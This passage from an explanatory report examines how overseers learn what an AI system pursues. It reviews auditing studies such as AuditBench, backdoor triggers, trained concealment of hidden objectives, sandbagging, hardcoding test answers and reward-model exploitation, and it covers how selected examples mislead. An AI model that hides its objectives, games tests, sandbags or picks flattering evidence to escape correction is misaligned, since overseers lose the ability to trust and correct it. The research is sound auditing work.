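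The methods from the robot experiments don't transfer easily to language models. The delivery robot's overseer has a list of three features, and whoever chooses her examples knows how much weight the robot gives each one. A language model comes with no such list. Its replies could depend on the user's tone, the user's employer, the mention of a law, or something nobody has named. Its developers know what reward they used in training, but the model may have learned to pursue something else. So usually nobody knows what the model is pursuing well enough to pick the few transcripts that would teach it to an overseer.

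Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change a model's reply. An overseer who sees one two-step detour around mud on a grid learns about every other such detour, but she may learn little from a model's reply to one prompt about its reply to a slightly different one. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained a model on 350 ordinary examples and 150 in which the prompt began with a rare string of characters and the reply was in French. The finished model switched to French when the string appeared, which an overseer could miss even after reading thousands of ordinary transcripts.

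### What takes the place of a demonstration

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for investigators, includes a model that is sceptical about AI regulation only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An overseer could learn this from three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What she sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt with its response | A question about a particular bill and a sceptical answer | Whether the model objects to this bill, to all AI laws or to all regulation |
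| A training document | A report of tests in which the model criticized AI laws | Whether the model learned to behave as the document describes |
| An internal feature | A pattern of activity that is strong on texts about AI governance and criticism of governments | Whether the pattern affects the model's answers, and in which direction |

A prompt with its response is the closest thing a language model has to a robot's demonstration, but an overseer can infer less from it. She can list the routes the delivery robot didn't take, and each one gives her an inequality, but a model could have answered the question about the bill in too many other ways for her to list and compare.

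People need access to the training data to read training documents, and access to the network to examine internal features. Researchers usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks the network's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. They name each pattern based on the texts that activate it most, although those texts can mislead them about what it responds to.

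### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score replies during training. The reward that favoured creature words at OpenAI had this kind of flaw. A model with the objective Marks and colleagues implanted would mention goblins because a reward model was likely to give replies that mentioned them a high score, whether or not the user wanted them.

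Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three detected it. This shows that people can uncover a hidden objective in a language model, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The organizers also can't repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

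The study introduced the technique of making a chat model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, and later investigators have adopted it. The model in the study had learned to keep its objective secret when writing as the assistant, but what it writes as the user may reveal the kinds of conversation it saw in training.

People have had less success detecting sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. In another auditing game, one team trained models to sandbag and a second team tried to identify them. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the ten detection methods reliably identified these models.

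A later copy of Marks and colleagues' model has 52 habits, each exploiting a supposed flaw in reward models. An overseer could learn all 52 from examples without realizing that they share a purpose. If she knew the purpose, she could predict that the model might adopt a new habit after reading about a new flaw. The copy does exploit some flaws that its training never demonstrated.

### AuditBench

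Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a repeatable test, so they used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half the versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version, in one of two ways, not to admit to its behaviour.

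The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. In every set-up it could converse with the model under investigation, and in most it also had one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and set-up. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and they counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The table gives results for some of the 13 set-ups.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
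|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue a text outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a helper that generates varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations staged by another program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

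The helper was a second AI model that wrote many different inputs, ran them and returned the results. Without it, none of the three techniques did better than ordinary conversation. The helper didn't know the hidden behaviour, so varied examples can be useful even when nobody knows the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool turns up relevant evidence but the agent using it still doesn't find the behaviour. One reason is that the agent often didn't use its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have made the model continue a text, it never did.

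Tools could also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They identified a model that always defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only talked to the model. But they identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 37 runs, compared with 60.

Even with good evidence, agents could fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. People might interpret such evidence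 better, but Merker and colleagues' participants also picked the wrong feature after watching a robot make a mistake.

The results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Across all set-ups, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs with the easiest group, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. With the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is most like a model that acquires an unwanted objective in ordinary training. Behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than any that develop more gradually.

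A success on AuditBench would give an overseer ten guesses, at least one of them correct, and she would still have to choose test cases to find out which. Many of AuditBench's 14 behaviours are habits, such as flattering the user, so even a correct guess might not explain what the model is pursuing.

### Asking the model

Nobody would have to infer a model's objective from examples if the model could state it, but a model may deny having an objective that it has learned, or been told, to hide. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried to overcome this by training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Each time, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

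Next, Li and colleagues gave the model tasks with a secret second objective. In one, they told it to arrange travel for a conference, book only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and keep this restriction secret. When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the retrained model nearly always admitted it. The F1 score, which is high only if the model admits most real objectives and rarely invents one, rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before retraining.

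These objectives were written in the model's prompt, so it could confess by repeating them. It described what it had been told to do whether or not it had succeeded. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to objectives acquired in ordinary training, which aren't written in the prompt, and that a model might learn to pursue such an objective without being able to put it into words.

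The retraining also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% of the time to 61%. Some of the confessions could therefore have occurred because the model was less inclined to obey the instruction to keep quiet, though Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) tested whether models could report something closer to a reward function, the weights they give to different attributes when making choices. The models had learned these weights through training and could report them accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement extended to some decisions the models hadn't learned in this way.

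Shenoy and colleagues trained models to describe behaviour that nobody has listed in advance. They created hundreds of versions of a language model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single add-on to the network, called an introspection adapter, that made every version describe its own behaviour. They can attach the adapter to new models derived from the same original. An AuditBench investigator using it succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

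The adapter's results on the copy of the auditing-game model are more informative about objectives. When asked 100 general questions, the model described 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter, up from two without it. It never mentioned the purpose behind these habits, which was to score well with reward models.

The adapter can also give wrong answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried it on seven hidden behaviours, and its success ranged from nearly perfect to zero. Where it failed completely, more than 95% of the time it described a behaviour that the model didn't have. They therefore trained a separate adapter for each model, using the data that had given the model its behaviour. This detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false descriptions. It also reported broad misalignment that wasn't obvious from reading the training examples. But an auditor can use this method only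 if she has the model's training data.

Without special training, a model's account of itself may not describe that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, then measured how often they did. Across nine sets of tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead predicted each model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The models were apparently describing how AI assistants tend to behave.

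### Inferring a reward from replies

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's replies before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the replies. This kind of training usually balances a higher score against staying close to the original model. If it finds the best balance, then

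P_after(reply) ∝ P_before(reply) × e^(R/β)

where R is the reward for the reply and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. For two replies a and b to the same prompt, this gives

R(a) − R(b) = β × [ln(P_after(a)/P_before(a)) − ln(P_after(b)/P_before(b))]

Suppose training doubles the probability of a long reply and halves that of a short one. The reward for the long reply must then be β × ln 4, or about 1.4β, higher than the reward for the short one. The delivery robot's overseer can learn less from a detour, only that one route is at least as good as another, not how much better it is. But the formula can't compare replies to different prompts, because adding a constant to the reward for every reply to one prompt leaves the probabilities of those replies unchanged.

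Nobody can list every possible reply, so Beigi and colleagues trained a program to pick out the retrained model's reply from a set of five, in which the other four came from the original model. The score it learns to give each reply is the inferred reward. In tests with five known reward models, the inferred and true rewards agreed on which of two replies was better 84% to 88% of the time. The researchers also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated these models' replies above those of models trained on the true rewards 46% to 49% of the time, which is close to even.

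Inferring the reward takes far more examples than a person could read. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of replies and 0.89 with 50,000. To make the inferred reward readable, Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split it into weighted features. Another language model read the passages that activated each feature most and gave the feature a name. In a case where training had made the model too wordy, they found 22 features that contributed to the problem, including elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

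An overseer could learn from a list like this, since it supplies the features and weights that were assumed in the robot experiments. But to identify the harmful features, Beigi and colleagues needed about 100 to 500 examples that someone had already labelled as showing a particular fault. The method can therefore explain a known fault but may miss an unexpected one. They also didn't test whether people who read the list could predict the model's replies.

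Other work on language models has met the same ambiguity as work on robots. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) inferred rewards of the form w·φ for two very small models trained to avoid toxic language, using the model's internal activity as the features. At least eight of the inferred reward functions separated toxic from harmless text about equally well, but some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see an advantage in having several interpretations to choose from, but an overseer who has to predict the model's behavior in an unfamiliar setting would want to know which one is right. She also couldn't learn much by reading the weights, because these features, unlike mud and steps, have no names.

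In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a range of possible rewards and narrow it as they add more pairs of replies. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. The range was wider for text unlike the examples the method had learned from, which made it a useful warning sign. After the first of five rounds, the range was still wide, and a model trained on its average reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing off-topic fragments. Models trained on rewards from later rounds stayed fluent and became less toxic.

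Bou and colleagues measure progress by the volume of rewards still possible, a measure Brown and Niekum had found to be a poor guide for robots. Processing the data in five rounds instead of one made this volume far smaller, but accuracy was similar. A smaller volume therefore doesn't show that an overseer could predict the model any better.

All three studies check the inferred reward against the reward used in training. This is reasonable if the model learned to pursue that reward. If the model learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did, a perfect method would recover that goal and fail the check.

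### Learning through conversation

A language model can also be the teacher. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models explain themselves to people over many turns of conversation. The model would track what the person knows and where she is confused, and choose its explanations accordingly. Lee and colleagues' particle filter did something similar for people learning about the delivery robot, but it could track only their beliefs about a few weights. A language model could respond to any misunderstanding the learner put into words.

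The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples. In one, a chess program extends the AlphaZero lessons by setting puzzles at the edge of a player's ability and answering questions about them. In another, researchers alter a model's internal activity while it explains what it is doing. A model trying to deceive them would have to keep its explanation consistent with what they could see inside it.

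Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and they recommend examining such a model's internals instead. Their approach therefore suits an overseer who already has good reason to think the model is cooperative, because the model chooses what evidence the overseer sees.

Conversations are also hard to test. Each person asks different questions, so two overseers can learn different things about the same model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to reproduce results and isolate causes, and that the reason a model fluently gives may not be the real one. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check. That would help an overseer's colleagues find factual errors, but they would still have to test her predictions to find out what she had learned.

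### Whether people predict the model better

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured people's predictions directly. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with a language model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a variation of the question. For instance, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, participants also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

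People predicted the model's answers more accurately when they had its explanations. The explanations came in the second phase, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as stand-ins for people. Explanations improved the weaker one's score by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stand-ins could decline to guess, so some of their improvement may come from guessing more often. The stronger one already predicted the model fairly well without explanations, so it had less to gain. An overseer who knows a model well may also learn less from its explanations than a newcomer.

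This study used factual questions and the model's own explanations. It didn't test whether people can learn what a model is pursuing, or whether some examples teach them more than others. The closest tests of examples used AI systems as learners.

In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 read a record of how another model had behaved and predicted its behaviour in new conditions. The predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the true rates, compared with 0.19 when the model read its own record. A simple average of how other models behaved did better than either, at 0.53. An overseer who is familiar with AI assistants may therefore learn little from typical examples of a new one. Showing her where it differs from the others would make more sense. Blandfort and Pawar found that models differed most in tests where they had to follow a policy while carrying out a task, and least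 in which subjects they found difficult.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested how much examples add to a written definition. The researchers gave a language model the name and definition of a criterion, sometimes with examples that did and didn't satisfy it, and measured how much of the criterion could be recovered from the message. In one version with 236 criteria, adding examples raised the average from 0.046 to 0.048 bits. That average understates any effect, because for 131 of the criteria no examples met the selection rule. But across all versions of the test, examples chosen by any method did no better than arbitrary ones with the same kind of label.

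This is evidence that carefully selecting examples doesn't help much when a good definition is already available. But an auditor who doesn't yet know the objective has no definition to give. People also have limits on memory and attention that a language model reading a short list doesn't have, and in Lee and colleagues' robot experiments, how the examples were presented greatly affected what people learned.

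## How can true examples give a false picture?

An overseer can watch ten genuine examples of a system behaving well and learn nothing about whether it is safe. The conclusions she can draw depend on the selection rule, which is how someone picked the examples from all those available.

Suppose a safe system errs in 1% of cases and an unsafe one in 30%, and the overseer starts out thinking that the system in front of her is equally likely to be either. She then sees ten runs without an error. If they are a random sample, the chance of this is 0.99^10, or about 90%, for a safe system and 0.7^10, or about 3%, for an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule,

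P(safe | ten good runs) = 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.028) ≈ 97%

Now suppose someone shows her only good runs and can always find ten, which isn't hard because even the unsafe system gets 70% of cases right. She will see ten good runs with either kind of system, so both probabilities are 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Her belief should stay where it started, even if the ten runs happen to be the same ones a random sample would have contained.

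Selection does less damage when the selector has few runs to choose from:

| Selection rule | Chance of ten good runs if safe | Chance if unsafe | Belief in safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs at random | 90% | 3% | 97% |
| Ten good runs out of 12 | Over 99% | 25% | 80% |
| Ten good runs out of 20 | Over 99% | 98% | 50% |

An overseer rarely knows for certain how the runs she sees were chosen. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is showing her only good runs, seeing ten good runs should raise her belief that the system is safe to 88%, and seeing 20 should raise it to 89%. But seeing 100 should leave it at only 81%. Even a safe system errs about once in 100 runs, so 100 runs without an error suggest that someone left the errors out, and she should raise her estimate of that chance from 10% to 38%.

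Failures can mislead in the same way. A system that fails 1% of the time will fail about ten times in 1,000 runs, and someone who shows only those ten failures can make the system look hopeless.

### What learners assume about the selector

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe three assumptions a learner can make about where examples come from. In weak sampling, someone picks a case at random and reports the answer. In strong sampling, someone picks at random from the cases where the answer is yes. In pedagogical sampling, a helpful teacher picks the case that will most help the learner reach the truth.

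The delivery robot shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an overseer thinks the robot is equally likely to avoid only mud or to avoid both mud and flower beds. She sees one example, in which it goes around some mud.

| What she assumes about the example | Chance that the robot avoids only mud |
|---|---|
| Someone picked mud or flowers at random and recorded what the robot did | 50% |
| Someone picked at random from the things the robot avoids | 67% |
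| A helpful teacher picked one thing the robot avoids | 75%, rising towards 100% |

The 67% arises because a robot that avoids both would have supplied a mud example only half the time. The last row requires the teacher and the learner to reason about each other, which Shafto and colleagues express in a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

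Here d is the example, h is a hypothesis such as "the robot avoids only mud", and P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was before seeing d. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the examples that work best. If α is zero, the teacher picks at random among true examples. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1.

One way to solve the equations is to alternate between them. A learner who assumes random picking would give "only mud" 50% after a mud example, while a flower example would make her certain that the robot avoids both. If the robot does avoid both, a teacher who knows this will favour the flower example by two to one, and so will show mud only a third of the time. A learner who expects this puts the chance of "only mud" at 1 / (1 + ⅓), or 75%. A teacher who expects that has even less reason to show mud, and the next two rounds raise the learner's estimate to 83% and then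 88%. After enough rounds, she is practically certain that the robot ignores flower beds, although she has never seen it near one. She is right if the teacher did reason this way, but she has no grounds for her certainty if someone simply recorded the first obstacle the robot met.

Shafto and colleagues tested the equations on 73 undergraduates with a game in which one player marks points on a board to help another guess a hidden rectangle. Students in the teacher's role chose points much as the equations predict. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those they placed outside were near its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen their points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners (p < 0.001). A third group chose their own points and showed no such tendency (p = 0.32). But this group chose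 without knowing where the rectangle was and so saw different points, which means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a teacher chose them.

### Showing and doing

People also perform a task differently when they want someone to learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) adapts the teacher's equation to demonstrations, replacing d with a route and h with a reward function. It reports two experiments with 60 online participants each. Half of the participants earned a bonus for doing the task, and the other half for how well a partner learned from watching them.

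In the first experiment, people walked to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some routes made the goal clear early. People who were demonstrating the task took such a route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing it (p < 0.001).

The second experiment used coloured tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. People doing the task went straight to the finish. People demonstrating it wandered over the safe colours and sometimes paced back and forth between them. They returned to cells they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task (p < 0.01). The extra steps lost them no points.

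Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that the routes come from someone simply doing a task. It learned the rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. But the researchers had restricted the program so that no colour could be worth more than zero. Without that restriction, it could have inferred from someone's pacing on purple tiles that purple earns points. An overseer could make this mistake about a robot that crosses a lawn several times to show her that grass is safe. She could also make the opposite mistake, by treating an ordinary run as a lesson and looking for a reason behind an arbitrary turn.

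### Treating what is missing as evidence

Brown and Niekum built a learner that makes the pedagogical assumption on purpose. A standard learner asks only how well each candidate reward function explains the robot's moves. Brown and Niekum multiply this by a second factor:

P(D | R) ∝ e^(−λ × gap) × P(moves in D | R)

where D is the set of demonstrations and R is a candidate reward function. To find the gap, the program runs Set Cover Optimal Teaching to work out which demonstrations a good teacher would have used for R. It then compares how fully those demonstrations and the real ones pin R down. A large gap counts against R, and λ is how confident the learner is that a teacher chose the demonstrations. If λ is zero, the learner is an ordinary one.

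In one example, a robot moves along a row of orange, white and black cells, and several policies could explain the single run the learner sees. An ordinary learner treats them as equally likely. Brown and Niekum's learner assumes that a good teacher chose the run. To show that the robot preferred black to everything else, such a teacher would have started it at the far left and let it go all the way to the right. The teacher didn't, so the learner favours a policy that ranks orange and black equally, above white.

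The researchers also compared the two learners on a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, using 50 random reward functions. Their learner learned more from the same demonstrations. But they had used set cover to choose those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about its teacher was true by design. If someone picked the demonstrations carelessly, the same reasoning would lead the learner to confident conclusions that the person never meant to teach.

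Young children reason in a similar way, which can stop them from discovering things. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up and play music, and had a hidden mirror. In the first group, an adult said she would show the children how her toy worked, then made it squeak. In the second, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. The third group saw her make the toy squeak as if by accident, and the fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

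| What the children saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An accident | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

On all three measures, the children who had a complete lesson differed significantly from the others. The adult's claim to be showing how the toy worked doesn't explain this by itself, because the children in the interrupted group heard the same words. The interrupted group differed from the complete-lesson group only in having a reason to think she might have gone on to show more.

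A second experiment, with 64 children, found a similar effect when the lesson was for another child. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children she taught directly. Those who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect a lesson for another child to suit them too, though they may have paid less attention to the one for their parent. If adults reason the same way, an overseer who watches a demonstration prepared for her colleagues may also assume that it covers everything she needs.

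The children missed only about half a function each on average, but they missed it because they stopped looking. Trying a few more parts of the toy would have corrected their mistake, but they had less reason to try because they thought they had seen everything. An overseer who takes a demonstration as complete has the same reason not to run her own tests. This kind of inference might also explain why Huang and colleagues' participants, after seeing a car merge only ahead of other vehicles, expected it never to merge behind them.

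### Misleading without lying

Someone who wants to hide a system's faults can exploit this trust. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, distinguish lying from two alternatives that are less likely to be detected: misleading people with true information, and telling them little or nothing relevant. They add that a person has to reveal something in order to mislead. Suppose a seller knows that the delivery robot drives over flower beds. He could show it crossing bare ground, which would be uninformative. Or he could show it carefully going round several patches of mud, so that the buyer assumes it avoids flower beds too.

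The teacher's equation covers all these motives. The sender picks examples that raise the learner's belief in the truth if α is positive and lower it if α is negative, but even then can't show anything false. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, report that senders tend to mislead in the way this model predicts. They tested whether receivers can cope with being misled.

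Two experiments, each with about 800 people, used a version of the rectangle game. A fictional student called Ellie supplied four clues for each of eight rectangles. In some groups, people read that she was trying to help, that a computer had picked the clues at random, or that she could not lie but would earn more if they guessed badly. This dishonest Ellie came in two versions, a misleading one who expected people to trust her and an uninformative one who knew that they didn't. Other groups read nothing about her motives and had only the clues.

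For two of the rectangles, everyone saw the same points. Someone who trusts Ellie should draw a rectangle tightly around the points that are inside the correct one. Someone who knows that Ellie wants them to guess badly should usually draw a much larger one. In the first experiment, people in every group drew fairly tight rectangles, as if Ellie were helping them. In the second, they saw the correct answer after every other rectangle. The groups with an unhelpful Ellie then drew wider rectangles, but only as wide as the model predicts for random clues. They had learned not to trust her, but not how to correct for what she was doing, and many said that they had guessed.

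Afterwards, people said how they thought Ellie had chosen her clues. The table gives the percentage who were right for each way the clues were really chosen.

| Group | Helpful clues | Random clues | Misleading clues | Uninformative clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, told her motive | 82% | 64% | 83% | 89% |
| First experiment, not told | 46% | 30% | 5% | 47% |
| Second experiment, told her motive | 94% | 51% | 81% | 82% |
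| Second experiment, not told | 76% | 30% | 3% | 47% |

For the two dishonest approaches, the researchers accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative" as correct. These were two of the four possible answers, so people guessing at random would have been right half the time. Only 5% and 3% of those who weren't told about the misleading Ellie recognized her as unhelpful, which is too few for them to have been merely guessing. Nearly all of them thought her clues were helpful or random, even in the second experiment, where they had repeatedly seen how far the true rectangles were from what the clues suggested.

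Alister and colleagues point out that the game is abstract and that people may do better with a familiar subject. They also assumed that people began with no expectations about the rectangle's size, which probably exaggerates how far people fell short of the model. In a later paper, *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), they conclude that people in this task assumed good intentions unless they received explicit feedback, and adjusted too little even then. They had suggested in 2023 that playing the deceiver first might help, but another of their papers, *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, reports that it does not.

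An overseer may therefore know that a developer has a reason to make its system look good and still not know what to conclude from the developer's examples. In the opening calculation, she only had to return to her starting belief of 50%. If the selector chooses examples to support a particular false conclusion, she also has to work out what that conclusion is.

### Accurate explanations that omit the reason

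An explanation can also mislead through what it leaves out, even if it predicts a system's decisions almost perfectly. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed this with a bail model that predicts whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted it to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the other two. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could also show people the model itself.

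Next, they had a program write three explanations of the model, also as if-then rules, and specified which facts to mention. Each explanation's fidelity is the percentage of cases in which its rules give the same answer as the model. They divided 41 of the students into four groups, and each group saw either the model or one of the explanations. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

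| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between the groups that saw race and gender and those that didn't is far too large to be chance. The reasons the students gave also mostly concerned race and gender. Like the children with the toy, the students assumed that what the explanation left out was absent from the model, even though the researchers had warned them that the rules only described correlations.

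An explanation can omit the real reason and still be accurate because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can even match the model's predictions perfectly. In their example, two features always have the same value, the model uses only the one people object to, and the explanation uses only the other. Similarly, if mud and staircases always occurred together, "it goes round mud" would correctly predict every run of a delivery robot that was actually avoiding stairs.

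Fidelity is also an average. At 98.2%, the explanation gives the wrong answer for 18 defendants in 1,000, and an overseer can't tell from that figure alone whether most of those 18 belong to one racial group.

The other six students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one that set out its rules separately for each race. Only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that asking questions can protect people from a misleading selection, but with only six students, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would trust the model runs from under 1% to 64%.

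### The strongest examples of an internal feature

A rule for selecting examples can mislead people even if no one intends it to. To learn what a part of a language model responds to, researchers often collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Each text is a true example, but together they can suggest a meaning that the part doesn't have.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to respond to something different in each collection of text the researchers tested. BERT is a language model that represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activity of one neuron. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs, so it seemed to be a neuron for song titles. In a set of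 Wikipedia sentences, those that activated it most strongly described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences without knowing how the program had picked them. Two people read each set, and the table gives the percentage of sets in which both found a pattern.

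| How the program picked the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activity of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest activity along a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did, so finding a pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Similarly, ten good runs are no evidence that a system is safe if an unsafe system would have produced them too. Neurons also had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four collections of text.

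We can picture each sentence as a point on a map, with a neuron's activity measuring how far north the point is. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten northernmost Quora questions are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Wikipedia's sentences occupy another part of the map, where the ten northernmost share a different topic. Neither topic has to be related to being north. In support of this account, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple program could usually identify which collection a sentence came from by its position. The strongest examples also resembled their neighbours more when readers had found a pattern in them (p = 0.0004).

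Readers contributed to the illusion as well. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets of sentences, while another found 23 in 40 sets.

Some directions on the map do have a consistent meaning. When Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at a neuron's whole range of activity instead of just its peak, they found words that became steadily more or less common as the activity rose. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, far more often than chance would produce. But they argue that such a meaning is hard to recognize from the strongest examples alone, since those sentences usually have other things in common too.

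The experiment tested single neurons and random mixtures in one early model, so its percentages don't apply to the features that sparse autoencoders find in current models. The risk remains, because researchers often name those features in the same way. In Beigi and colleagues' study of a wordy model, another language model named the features. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) makes a related criticism of a project that used GPT-4 to explain neurons. It argues that this makes the explanation "a black-box method again", because the explanation depends on a second model's prediction.

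More varied text offers some protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a large, diverse collection of text to study neurons that each promote one particular next word. For every neuron examined, the strongest examples came from at least two parts of the collection, which makes it less likely that a pattern reflects only one kind of writing. Two parts is not many, though, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its peak only in certain contexts. It also left activity below the peak for later research. An auditor who knows only a feature's strongest examples has the same gap, because most of the text that activates the feature does so less strongly.

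## Who should choose the examples, and how can the choice be checked?

An overseer can get examples from the AI system, its developer or an independent auditor, or find them by running her own tests. Whoever chooses the examples should know which cases are revealing and have a reason to show them, but the overseer can't count on any of these four options to meet both requirements.

| Selector | What it knows | What it gains |
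|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Possibly the most about what it would do in cases nobody has tried | If it is misaligned, a flattering selection protects it from correction |
| The developer | The training data, the reward and its own test results | Sales and approval if the system looks good, but cheaper repairs if faults appear early |
| An auditor | How other systems fail, and whatever the developer lets it see | A reputation for finding faults, but perhaps also repeat work from a satisfied developer |
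| The overseer | Where she will use the system and what would count as harm there | An accurate picture, though finding nothing wrong means less work |

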